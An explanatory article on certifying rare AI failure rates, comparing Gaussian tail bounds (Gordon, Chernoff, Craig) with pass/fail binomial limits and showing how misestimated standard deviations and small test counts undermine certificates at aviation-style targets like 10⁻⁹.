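# Can Gaussian tail bounds certify rare failure rates of AI systems?

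## What does it mean to certify a rare failure rate, and where does the bell curve come in?

Certifying a rare failure rate means giving evidence, from a limited number of tests, that a system fails less often than a stated limit. The practice comes from safety engineering. Aircraft makers must show that a dangerous fault is extremely unlikely before an aircraft carries passengers, and some researchers now want regulators to ask for similar evidence about AI systems. But the rarer the failure, the fewer examples the tests turn up, and below some rate they turn up none. Many methods for getting around this problem rely at some point on the normal distribution, also called the Gaussian or bell curve, because its formula gives a probability for events far rarer than any in the data. How far that probability can be trusted depends on the reasons for thinking the curve applies.

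### Failure rates and certificates

The failure rate, p, is the probability that one use of the system, drawn from a stated distribution of uses, ends in a defined failure. It therefore depends on which uses are included and what counts as a failure. A chatbot may fail far more often on prompts written by attackers than on ordinary customer traffic. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe answer a thousand times and a harmful one the next time. The per-prompt failure rate is the probability that a single sampled answer to a fixed prompt is a failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this rate in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, arguing that most safety evaluations vary the prompts but sample only one or a few answers to each.

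A certificate states that the failure rate is below a specific limit, at a given confidence level and under explicit assumptions. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* gives a typical form, in which the true failure probability is, with 99.9% confidence, no greater than the limit computed from the tests. DNV, which assesses the safety of ships and industrial systems, requires that the simulator or test rig resemble the real system well enough, that the assumed operating conditions be the right ones, and that the method's statistical requirements hold.

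The confidence level is the share of repeated evaluations in which the certifying procedure would give a correct upper limit on the failure rate. At 99.9%, about one evaluation in a thousand may give a limit that is too low, and nothing in the result would reveal the error. The confidence level describes the procedure, not the probability that this particular system is safe.

Numbers that look alike in a safety report can differ in strength. A limit computed from a count of passes and failures holds for any distribution of scores, provided that the tests are independent draws from the stated uses, while a limit computed from a bell curve relies on the bell curve being right. A best estimate, however small, does not bound the failure rate. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* contains an example of such an estimate. Suppose that a detector flags an action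 as catastrophic only when 20 features of a network are active together, and that each is active with probability 1 in 100. Multiplying the 20 probabilities gives 10⁻⁴⁰, but this assumes that the features are independent. If they were always active together, the probability would be 1 in 100.

### Why one in a million can be too often

Angell and colleagues use the case of a service with one million uses a day (n) and a failure rate of 10⁻⁶, or one in a million (p). The expected number of failures is n × p, or one a day. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 63%, so roughly 37% of days have no failures, while some have two or three. Over a week, the chance of at least one failure rises to 99.9%. A footnote in the paper treats the expected count and the chance as the same number, but n × p approximates the chance only when n × p is far below 1.

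The 63% figure also assumes that failures are independent from one use to the next, but the expected count does not. If a bad prompt spreads on social media, failures cluster, so more days have few or no failures and some have many more, while the average stays the same.

Large services handle well over a million uses. More than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health information, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), citing an OpenAI report. Across all subjects, United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. The number is probably higher now, because ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users then and now has more than 1 billion users, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). The table gives the expected failures per day, counting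 one question for each person who asks about health.

| Uses per day | Rate 10⁻⁴ | Rate 10⁻⁶ | Rate 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 1 | 0.001 (one in about 2.7 years) |
| 40 million | 4,000 | 40 | 0.04 (one in 25 days) |
| 2.5 billion | 250,000 | 2,500 | 2.5 |

Whether these numbers are acceptable depends on how harmful the failure is. Forty rude answers a day out of 40 million would be acceptable to most people, but forty dangerous dosing instructions might not be.

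### The aviation target of 10⁻⁹

The figure of one in a billion comes from civil aviation. *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, a European guidance text on aircraft systems, explains how it was derived. Historically there had been about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about 10% of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems. That makes about one system-caused accident per ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, and it seemed reasonable that new designs should do no worse. But engineers could not check a design against this total until they had analysed all the aircraft's systems together. The text therefore assumes, "arbitrarily", that an aircraft has about 100 potential failure conditions that could prevent it from flying on and landing safely. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by 100 gives each condition a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

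The number is still in use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency plans to apply it to electric vertical take-off aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

AI proposals borrow the figure mainly because AI law has none. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that the EU AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST both call for developers to manage risk but set no numerical limit on acceptable risk. They cite aviation as evidence that a very complex system can have such a limit, which experts debated for decades before publicly committing to it. In their scheme, an authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions the system must handle. The developer then uses tests to compute an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system passes only if that bound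 is no higher than the authority's figure. Their worked example, an automatic emergency braking system for cars, uses a figure of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour.

Separating the choice of limit from the measurement is sensible, since testing can't settle how much risk the public should accept. But the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour is harder to apply to AI systems, partly because of its unit. A contributor to the safety mailing list thread *Difference between software reliability and astrology* quotes aviation wording from 1988 under which an "extremely improbable" failure is one that nobody expects in the whole operational life of all airplanes of one type. If 2,000 such aircraft each fly 50,000 hours, the fleet flies 100 million hours, and a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives 0.1 expected failures of a given kind over its life. ChatGPT received about 100 million messages in a single hour in mid-2025,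 so a limit of 10⁻⁹ per message would allow about 0.1 expected failures every hour. A car raises the opposite problem, because a camera system that classifies 30 images a second makes 108,000 decisions an hour. If any one wrong decision counted as a failure, 10⁻⁹ per hour would leave only about 10⁻¹⁴ for each image.

Aviation engineers also show that an aircraft meets the 10⁻⁹ limit by calculating from the failure rates of its parts, not by flying a billion hours and counting failures. If a component fails once in 100,000 hours and the aircraft carries two that fail independently, both fail in the same hour with probability 10⁻¹⁰. The requirement as usually stated excludes software faults, for which the industry relies on DO-178, a standard for how developers write, trace and check code. The precedent therefore supports having a numerical limit, but it gives much less support to the idea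 that testing can show that software, let alone a neural network, meets a limit of 10⁻⁹.

### Scores, thresholds and the normal curve

Running a billion tests is usually impractical, so evaluators try to get more information from each one. A pass/fail record doesn't distinguish a near failure from a comfortable pass. A score does. It is a number taken from the model or from a judge (often a second model that grades the answers), and the test counts as a failure if the score crosses a threshold. Angell and colleagues use a judge that grades each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 for harmfulness, and they count 0.75 and above as harmful. Five grades are too coarse for a bell curve. Levy and Perl's score, the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer, can vary continuously, so fitting a bell curve to it at least makes sense.

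Two numbers determine a normal distribution: the mean, μ, which is the average, and the standard deviation, σ, which measures the typical distance from the mean. About 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean, 95% within two and 99.7% within three. The height of the curve at z standard deviations from the mean is proportional to exp(−z²/2). Because z is squared, each further standard deviation cuts the probability by a larger factor than the one before.

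The tail is the probability that a random quantity exceeds a given high value. If scores are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and failure begins at a threshold T, the failure rate is the tail beyond z = (T − μ)/σ standard deviations above the mean, written Q(z) and called the Q-function. At z = 6 it is about 10⁻⁹, so a system whose average score is six standard deviations below the threshold would just about meet the aviation number, if its scores were normal that far out. Many quantities have heavy tails, which fall far more slowly than the normal tail.

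### Three uses of a normal tail

Arguments about AI failure rates bring in the normal tail for different jobs, and a defence of one is no defence of another.

The bell curve is most familiar as a way to describe the error in a measured failure rate. An evaluator runs n tests, counts the failures and reports the fraction. A fresh batch of tests would give a slightly different fraction, and when failures are plentiful, these fractions follow nearly a bell curve around the true rate p, with standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 failures in 10,000 tests, the evaluator can report 1%, give or take about 0.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. This works even if the model's scores are not normally distributed, or if there are no scores at all, but it requires enough failures. If there are none, using the measured rate of zero for p gives a standard deviation of zero, which wrongly implies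 that the true rate is known exactly.

A more ambitious approach is to fit a bell curve to the scores and extend it to the failure threshold. This is extrapolation, which means using an assumed tail shape to estimate the probability of values more extreme than any in the data. RoMA, the testing method on which Levy and Perl build, makes many small random changes to an input, records the scores, checks whether they look normal (transforming them if they do not) and calculates the failure probability from the fitted curve. The Alignment Research Center describes a related idea that approximates the activity of each layer inside the network with a many-dimensional normal distribution, though its researchers report that their experiments had not yet beaten ordinary rare-event sampling. An extrapolated estimate depends on the shape of the curve where there are no observations. The highest of 10,000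 normal scores usually lies a little under four standard deviations above the mean, so if the threshold is at six, the shape of the curve over roughly the last two standard deviations is assumed.

In the remaining case, the evaluator uses a random number generator to add normal noise with a chosen standard deviation σ to the input, then runs the system on the result. The noise is normal by construction, so no one has to test whether it is. Changing the input by a distance r has the same effect as shifting the noise by r/σ standard deviations, and the normal tail limits how much this can raise the share of noisy copies on which the system fails. This argument can be a proof. It does not apply if the deployed system runs without the noise, or if the dangerous change is not small by the calculation's measure of distance, as when a user rewords a request.

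These jobs are easy to confuse. In the braking example, one of the tests adds normal noise to camera images to imitate an ageing sensor, and the method then fits a normal curve to the network's scores. The scores may not be normal even though the noise is normal by construction. As the Alignment Research Center notes, a normal quantity passed through a nonlinear function is typically no longer normal, and a neural network is a long chain of such functions.

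### Two running examples

The calculations below use two cases. In the first, an evaluator runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no failures. A system with a failure rate of 10⁻³ would almost never pass every test. A system with a rate of 10⁻⁴ would do so 37% of the time, one with a rate of 10⁻⁶ 99% of the time, and one with a rate of 10⁻⁹ practically always. Passing every test is therefore good evidence against a failure rate of one in a thousand, but it barely helps distinguish one in a million from one in a billion.

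In the other, the evaluator has scores with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, and the failure threshold is 100. The average is six standard deviations below the threshold, so under a fitted normal curve, the failure rate is about 10⁻⁹.

The evaluator who kept the scores can get a far smaller figure than the pass/fail count could support from the same 10,000 answers, mostly because of the assumed bell curve. Suppose one use in 100,000 contains a phrase that pushes the score past the threshold. Ten thousand tests will miss it about 90% of the time. When they do, the average and standard deviation don't change, and the fitted curve still gives a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. The true rate is at least 10⁻⁵, which is ten thousand times higher.

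## How large is the normal tail, and how close are its bounds?

A normally distributed score has a probability of about 10⁻⁹ of landing more than six standard deviations above its average. This probability is an integral with no simple formula, so mathematicians and engineers have long used upper and lower bounds on it. Software now computes the integral to many digits, but the bounds still appear in proofs where an exact value would be awkward to handle. The best known, the Chernoff bound, also applies to many quantities that are not normally distributed.

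### The Q-function and its values

A standard normal variable, Z, has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The height of its bell curve at t, known as the density, is φ(t) = exp(−t²/2)/√(2π), where the factor √(2π) makes the total area under the curve equal to 1. The Q-function is the area to the right of x:

Q(x) = ∫ₓ^∞ φ(t) dt

Q(1) is about 16%, because about 32% of values lie more than one standard deviation from the mean and half of those are above it.

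Côté, Psaromiligkos and Gross (2012), in *A Chernoff-type Lower Bound for the Gaussian Q-function*, note that no finite combination of powers, exponentials and logarithms equals this integral. Most programming languages provide the related error function, erf(y) = (2/√π) ∫₀^y exp(−t²) dt, and its complement, erfc(y) = 1 − erf(y). Rescaling the variable by √2 gives Q(x) = ½ erfc(x/√2).

| x | Q(x) | About one in | Times smaller than the row before |
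|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.159 | 6.3 | |
| 2 | 0.0228 | 44 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.00135 | 741 | 17 |
| 4 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 31,600 | 43 |
| 5 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.49 million | 110 |
| 6 | 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.01 billion | 291 |

Rounding error can make software return zero for a far-tail probability. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, calculated the tail by subtracting the probability of staying below x from 1, and their software returned exactly zero from nine standard deviations onwards. Q(9) is about 10⁻¹⁹, but ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits, so 1 − 10⁻¹⁹ rounds to 1. Calling erfc directly avoids the subtraction. A safety report that gives a normal tail probability of exactly zero probably contains this error.

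### Bounds from the height of the curve

For large x, the tail is close to the density divided by x. To see that φ(x)/x is an upper bound, note that t is at least x everywhere in the tail, so multiplying the density by t/x can only increase the area. The larger area is easy to calculate, because tφ(t) is minus the derivative of φ(t):

Q(x) ≤ (1/x) ∫ₓ^∞ tφ(t) dt = φ(x)/x

*Fooling Thresholds of Halfspaces* (2026), a paper in theoretical computer science, uses this one-line argument together with a matching lower bound, xφ(x)/(1 + x²). Cook, in *Upper and lower bounds for the normal distribution function*, proves the lower bound using the gap g(x) = Q(x) − xφ(x)/(1 + x²). The gap is ½ at x = 0, and its derivative, −2φ(x)/(1 + x²)², is always negative. Both terms of the gap go to zero as x grows, so the gap decreases towards zero and must stay positive. Q(x) is therefore always greater than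 the lower bound.

Both bounds are easy to compute by hand. At x = 6, the density is 6.076 × 10⁻⁹. Dividing it by 6 gives the upper bound, 1.013 × 10⁻⁹, which is 2.6% above Q(6). Multiplying it by 6/37 gives the lower bound, 9.853 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 0.13% below Q(6).

The ratio Q(x)/φ(x) is called the Mills ratio, after J. P. Mills, who published a table of it in 1926. Dümbgen (2010), in *Bounding Standard Gaussian Tail Probabilities*, credits the pair of bounds to R. D. Gordon, who published them in 1941. The bounds are poor near x = 0, where the upper bound goes to infinity and the lower bound goes to zero while Q is ½, but studying rare failures doesn't require bounds there.

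Dümbgen also describes how to tighten them. The tail equals the density divided by a continued fraction:

Q(x) = φ(x) / (x + 1/(x + 2/(x + 3/(x + …))))

Cutting the continued fraction off after successive terms gives alternating upper and lower bounds. Keeping only the first x gives the upper bound φ(x)/x, and keeping x + 1/x gives Gordon's lower bound. The next upper bound is φ(x) times (x² + 2)/(x³ + 3x), and the next lower bound is φ(x) times x(x² + 5)/(x⁴ + 6x² + 3). *An explicit dimension-free isoperimetric plateau in the cube* (2026) proves both directly, and at x = 6 they differ by only about 0.01%. Anyone who knows that a quantity is normal, and knows its mean and standard deviation, can therefore bound its tail as tightly as they like.

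### The Chernoff bound

The Chernoff bound is much looser than the density bounds, but it needs less information. It starts from Markov's inequality: if Y is never negative, the probability that Y ≥ a is at most the average of Y divided by a. For example, at most a tenth of households can earn ten or more times the average income, since otherwise their earnings alone would exceed the total income of all households.

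Markov's inequality does not apply to Z itself, which is negative half the time. But exp(tZ) is always positive, and for any t > 0 it reaches exp(tx) exactly when Z reaches x. Markov's inequality then gives

Q(x) ≤ exp(−tx) × M(t)

where M(t), the average of exp(tZ), is the moment generating function. To find it for a normal variable, multiply exp(tz) by the density and collect the exponents. They add up to tz − z²/2, which is the same as t²/2 − (z − t)²/2. The part containing z describes an ordinary bell curve centred on t, and the area under that curve is 1. What remains is M(t) = exp(t²/2).

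The bound is now exp(t²/2 − tx), and it holds for every positive t, so one may pick the t that makes it smallest. The derivative of the exponent is t − x, which is zero at t = x, and this gives

Q(x) ≤ exp(−x²/2)

The bound depends strongly on t. At x = 6, it is 0.004 for t = 1 and 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ for t = 3. It reaches its minimum of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ at t = 6, then rises to 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ at t = 9.

*Sharper Gaussian Covers in the Bansal--Huang--Lee Coloring Framework* (2026) also inverts the bound to show that a point with tail probability p lies at most √(2 ln(1/p)) standard deviations above the mean. For p = 10⁻⁹, this gives 6.44, while the exact value is 6.00. In the example with an average score of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, an evaluator relying on the Chernoff bound would need a failure threshold of 104.4 instead of 100. The bound overstates the distance by only 7%, even though it overstates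 the probability by a factor of 15, because the tail falls so steeply.

The Chernoff bound is useful even though software can compute Q, because it also applies to variables that are not normal. The derivation used the normal distribution only to find the moment generating function M(t), so any mean-zero variable whose M(t) is at most exp(t²/2) has a tail of at most exp(−x²/2). Variables whose M(t) is at most that of a mean-zero normal variable with some standard deviation are called sub-Gaussian. The same method bounds the number of failures in a batch of pass/fail tests, but it gives no bound for a heavy-tailed quantity, whose M(t) is infinite for every positive t.

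### Half the Chernoff bound

For a normal variable, the Chernoff bound can be halved. The proof uses a formula that the engineer James Craig published in 1991, and TU Berlin's *MGF-Based Error Analysis and Craig's Formula* outlines how to derive the formula with a two-dimensional picture.

Draw two independent standard normal numbers and plot them as a point on a plane. The chance that the point lies to the right of a vertical line at distance x from the centre is Q(x), since only the horizontal coordinate matters. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre, and the chance that it is more than a distance r away is exp(−r²/2). Half of all directions lead away from the line and never meet it. In a direction that makes an angle θ with the vertical, on the line's side, the line is x/sin θ away. Averaging over all directions gives Craig's formula:

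Q(x) = (1/π) ∫₀^(π/2) exp(−x²/(2 sin²θ)) dθ

Every point on the line is at least x from the origin, so in a direction that meets the line, the chance of landing beyond it is at most exp(−x²/2). In the other directions the chance is zero. Half of all directions meet the line, so the average chance is at most ½ exp(−x²/2).

Chang, Cosman and Milstein (2011), in *Chernoff-Type Bounds for the Gaussian Error Function*, proved that no upper bound made of a single exponential can be tighter than ½ exp(−x²/2). In a bound of the form a exp(−bx²), a must be at least ½ because the tail is ½ at x = 0. If b were larger than ½, the expression would eventually drop below Gordon's lower bound and so below Q itself. The smallest bound of this form that holds for all x ≥ 0 therefore has a = b = ½.

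The halved bound can fail for sub-Gaussian variables that are not normal. A variable that equals +1 or −1 with equal probability has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a moment generating function of at most exp(t²/2), so the full Chernoff bound applies. The probability that the variable is at least 1 is 0.5. The Chernoff bound at x = 1 is 0.61, so it holds, but half of it is 0.30, which is too low. The density bound φ(1)/1 is also too low, at 0.24. An evaluator who has shown only that a score is sub-Gaussian therefore still needs the full Chernoff bound.

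### Lower bounds of the same form

A certificate needs an upper bound on the failure rate, but a lower bound can rule a system out. If a score is normal and its average lies 5.9 standard deviations below the threshold, the failure rate is at least 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ by Gordon's bound, so the system can't meet a limit of 10⁻⁹.

Q also has lower bounds with a single exponential, of the form a exp(−bx²), where b must be larger than ½. With b = ½ and any positive a, the expression eventually exceeds Q, because its ratio to Q grows in proportion to x. Chang and colleagues bound erfc(x), which equals 2Q(√2 x), so the matching condition is b > 1. They report that their one-term lower bound is about as tight as earlier work that needed eight exponential terms.

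Côté and colleagues give a whole family of such bounds, with one number, κ, to choose. For any κ of at least 1, Q(x) ≥ a exp(−κx²/2), where

a = exp(1/(π(κ − 1) + 2)) × √((κ − 1)(π(κ − 1) + 2)/π) / (2κ)

With κ = 1.1, a is about 0.19. A larger κ makes the bound fall faster but also allows a larger starting value a, at least for κ near 1. At a given x, κ = 1 + 1/x² works well. For x = 6, this gives κ = 37/36 and a bound only 0.1% below Q(6).

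Engineers use single-exponential bounds, despite the loss of accuracy, because they are easy to calculate with. A power or product of such terms is another term of the same kind, and their averages are often simple too. In one basic kind of radio link, the chance of misreading a bit is Q(√(2γ)), where γ is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Half the Chernoff bound gives an upper bound of ½ exp(−γ) on this chance. If γ varies from moment to moment, the average of exp(−γ) is the moment generating function of γ at −1. For a common model of fading signals with an average γ of 100, this gives an average error rate of at most 0.5%. The exact formula in TU Berlin's course text gives 0.25%. If γ were steady at 100, the error rate would be about 10⁻⁴⁵. Nearly all the errors come from brief moments when the signal almost disappears, and putting the average γ into the Q-function would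 miss them.

Adding exponential terms improves accuracy, but no fixed sum can keep its relative error small as x grows. Tanash and Riihonen (2020) show this in *Global Minimax Approximations and Bounds for the Gaussian Q-Function*, where they choose the coefficients to make the largest error as small as possible. As x grows, the sum becomes far too large compared with Q if its slowest-decaying term has b ≤ ½, and negligible compared with Q if that term has b > ½. They therefore minimise relative error only over a limited range of x.

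For rare failures, relative error matters more than absolute error. *Log-Quadratic Bounds for the Gaussian Q-function* (Mastin and Jaillet, 2013) gives an approximation whose absolute error is below 10⁻³. That is accurate enough for a probability of 10%, but Q(6) is about one in a billion, a million times smaller than 10⁻³, so an evaluator can't use this guarantee alone to estimate a failure rate that low.

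### The bounds side by side

The table gives each bound as a multiple of the exact tail, so 1 would be perfect.

| Formula | Type | x = 2 | x = 4 | x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ(x)/x | upper | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| xφ(x)/(1 + x²) | lower | 0.95 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| exp(−x²/2), Chernoff | upper | 5.9 | 10.6 | 15.4 |
| ½ exp(−x²/2) | upper | 3.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Côté and colleagues, κ = 1.1 | lower | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
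| Côté and colleagues, κ = 37/36 | lower | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.999 |

Relative to the true tail, the density bounds improve as x grows, while the Chernoff bound gets worse because it lacks the tail's factor of 1/x. For large x, the Chernoff bound is roughly 2.5·x times the true tail. Mastin and Jaillet remark that bounds of the Chernoff type may be loose for small x, which is true of the absolute gap. Half the Chernoff bound is 0.14 too high at x = 1 and less than 10⁻⁸ too high at x = 6. But at x = 6 it is also 7.7 times the true tail, which matters to an evaluator comparing it with a limit of 10⁻⁹.

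### What a misjudged standard deviation does

These comparisons assume that x is known. But x is (T − μ)/σ, and in practice the evaluator has to estimate both the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. Suppose the standard deviation of the scores in the example is 11 instead of 10. The threshold, 60 points above the mean, is then 5.45 standard deviations away instead of 6, and the tail probability rises from 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, a factor of about 25.

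A bound on the ratio of two normal tails confirms this without a computer. *Sharp convergence rate of the estimation error of LASSO* (2026) derives it by integrating Gordon's bounds from s to x. For 0 < s < x, the ratio Q(s)/Q(x) lies between exp((x² − s²)/2) and x/s times that amount. With x = 6 and s = 6/1.1, the tail probability rises by a factor of between 22.7 and 25.0. Almost all of the increase comes from the exponential, which depends on the square of the distance from the mean.

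The same mistake matters much less nearer the centre of the curve. The table shows how many times larger the tail is when the true standard deviation is larger than the evaluator believes.

| True standard deviation is larger by | Believed x = 2 | Believed x = 4 | Believed x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.05 | 1.18 | 1.44 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 4.4 | 25 |
| 20% | 2.1 | 14 | 291 |

An error in the mean matters too, though less. If the average score is 41 instead of 40, the threshold is 5.9 standard deviations away and the tail is 1.8 times larger.

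At six standard deviations, a 1% error in the standard deviation changes the tail probability by 44%, while the simple formula φ(x)/x is off by 2.6%. The Chernoff bound at x = 6 is 15 times the exact tail, but the true tail probability reaches that bound if the standard deviation is 8% larger than believed. For half the Chernoff bound, 6% is enough. Errors in the inputs therefore matter more than errors in the formulas, and choosing a more cautious formula does not correct a bad input. Putting an estimated standard deviation into an upper-bound formula gives a best estimate of the failure rate, not an upper bound, unless the evaluator also allows for how wrong the inputs could be.

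An evaluator who estimates the standard deviation σ from n independent, normal scores will typically be off by about σ/√(2n). For 10,000 scores this is 0.7% of σ, or about 1.4% either way at 95% confidence, which changes the tail at x = 6 by a factor of about 1.7. With only 100 scores, the 95% range is about 14% either way. If the estimate is 14% too low, a distance believed to be 6 standard deviations is really 5.16, and the true tail is about 125 times larger than calculated. These figures include only sampling error. If real users write more varied prompts than the test set contains, the standard deviation in deployment could easily be 10% larger, and more test prompts of the same kind would not reveal it.

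An estimate of the standard deviation that is right on average can still understate the tail probability. Taleb (2012), in *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past*, considers a threshold four standard deviations away when the true standard deviation is equally likely to be 20% higher or 20% lower than the estimate. The higher value adds far more to the tail than the lower one removes, so the average tail probability is about 7 times the original figure. At six standard deviations, it is about 145 times the original. Taleb then adds uncertainty about the size of the error, uncertainty about that uncertainty, and so on, until under some conditions the variance becomes infinite. The infinite variance requires an endless series of these layers, but the factor of 145 requires only the initial uncertainty about the standard deviation.

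Dowd and colleagues wrote about a case in which the inputs, or the curve itself, were badly wrong. In August 2007, after a Goldman Sachs hedge fund had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year, the bank's chief financial officer spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under a normal curve, a 25-standard-deviation loss has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁸ on any given day. If the bank had underestimated its standard deviation by a factor of five, each loss would have been a five-standard-deviation event, which a normal curve predicts about once in 14,000 years of trading. Several in a row would still be almost impossible, so even a fivefold increase in the standard deviation would not by itself make the normal curve fit these losses.

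## What can a given number of tests certify without assuming a bell curve?

An evaluator who doubts the estimated mean and standard deviation can ignore the scores and record only whether each test passed or failed. The number of failures follows a binomial distribution whatever the shape of the score distribution, so it can be used to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. With 10,000 tests and no failures, that limit is about one in 3,300 at 95% confidence, but a limit of one in a billion takes billions of tests.

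### The Chernoff bound for a count of failures

Suppose an evaluator runs n independent tests on a system with failure rate p, and K of them fail. The evaluator would wrongly certify the system if its failure rate is too high but few of the tests happen to fail. We therefore need the probability that K/n is at most a, where a is smaller than p.

The Chernoff method from the previous section works here with one change. Because the concern is too few failures, Markov's inequality goes on exp(−tK), which is at least exp(−tna) whenever K ≤ na. Each failed test multiplies this quantity by exp(−t) and each passed test leaves it alone, so a single test contributes an average factor of 1 − p + p·exp(−t). For independent tests the averages multiply:

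P(K ≤ na) ≤ [exp(ta) × (1 − p + p·exp(−t))]ⁿ

The right-hand side is smallest when exp(−t) = a(1 − p)/(p(1 − a)). Substituting this value gives

P(K ≤ na) ≤ exp(−n·D(a‖p)), where D(a‖p) = a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p))

D is the relative entropy between the two failure rates. It is zero when a equals p and grows as they move apart.

Hoeffding's inequality replaces D with something simpler and smaller. The second derivative of D with respect to a is 1/(a(1 − a)), which is never below 4, so D(a‖p) is at least 2(p − a)², and

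P(K ≤ na) ≤ exp(−2n(p − a)²)

Hoeffding's simpler bound can be much looser than the relative-entropy bound when failures are rare. If a system fails 1% of the time, the exact chance of two or fewer failures in 1,000 tests is 0.27%. The relative-entropy bound is 0.81%, which is still useful, but Hoeffding's is 88%.

### No failures, and the rule of three

When no test fails, a is 0 and D(0‖p) is −ln(1 − p), so the relative-entropy bound becomes (1 − p)ⁿ. This is exactly the probability that n independent tests all pass. Markov's inequality gives the exact probability here because the bound is tightest as t goes to infinity. As t grows, exp(−tK) stays at 1 if there are no failures and shrinks to 0 otherwise, so its average approaches the probability of no failures.

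To get a 95% upper limit, the evaluator finds the failure rate at which a clean record would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is close to −ln 0.05, or 2.996. After n tests with no failures, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is known as the rule of three. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 99.9% it becomes 6.9. The approximation is conservative because (1 − p)ⁿ never exceeds exp(−np).

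The first running example, 10,000 tests with no failures, therefore certifies a failure rate below 3 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence, or 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ at 99%. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 1.2% at 95% confidence from the same data, about 41 times higher.

The bell-curve formula for the error in a measured rate gives a limit of zero when no failures are observed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against using it for small evaluations of language models, where a perfect or a zero score is quite possible. They simulated evaluations with known true rates and found that, with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

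They recommend the Wilson interval, an adjusted bell-curve formula, over exact methods, which they consider too wide. That is reasonable for comparing models but less so for a certificate, because the main reason to use this kind of certificate is its guaranteed confidence level. After n tests with no failures, the one-sided 95% Wilson upper limit is about 2.7/n. A system with a true failure rate of 2.8/n has a 6.1% chance of passing all n tests, so the procedure would give it a limit below its true rate slightly more often than the promised 5%.

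### When one or two tests fail

The Clopper-Pearson limit extends the same reasoning to any number of failures. After k failures in n tests, the upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that solves

Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i tests fail. At this failure rate, a result as good as the one observed has a 5% chance. The guarantee follows directly. The limit falls below the true rate only when the count is so low that, at the true rate, a count that low or lower has less than a 5% chance. All such counts together therefore have less than a 5% chance.

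Many software packages report a two-sided 95% interval instead. After 10,000 tests without a failure, its upper end is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴, because it is a one-sided 97.5% limit.

The table gives one-sided 95% limits after 10,000 tests, in failures per 10,000 uses.

| Failures seen | Bell-curve formula | Clopper-Pearson | Relative-entropy Chernoff | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 122 |
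| 1 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 123 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 124 |
| 10 | 15.2 | 17.0 | 19.9 | 132 |

One failure raises the limit by 58%, and two failures slightly more than double it. Getting back to a limit of 3 in 10,000 requires about 15,800 tests if the plan allows for one failure and about 21,000 if it allows for two.

The evaluator has to choose the plan before seeing the results. Suppose the evaluator issues a certificate after 10,000 tests with no failures. If there is exactly one failure, the evaluator runs another 5,800 tests and issues the same certificate if those have no failures. A system whose true failure rate is at the limit has a 5% chance of getting the certificate at the first stage and another 2.6% chance of getting it at the second. The real confidence level is therefore about 92%, not 95%. Fixing the model after a failure and testing again is also a problem, because the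 earlier tests were of a different system.

### How many tests one in a billion takes

Certifying a failure rate below p at 99% confidence takes n = ln(0.01)/ln(1 − p) tests without a failure, which is about 4.6/p. For p = 10⁻⁹, this is 4.6 × 10⁹ tests. Hoeffding's inequality with a margin of 10⁻⁹ requires n = ln(100)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or 2.3 × 10¹⁸ tests.

| Limit to certify | Clean tests, 95% | Clean tests, 99% | Hoeffding, 99% |
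|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,600 | 2.3 million |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 230 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 2.3 × 10¹² |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

At the mid-2025 rate of 2.5 billion messages a day, ChatGPT would receive 4.6 billion messages in under two days and 2.3 × 10¹⁸ in about 2.5 million years.

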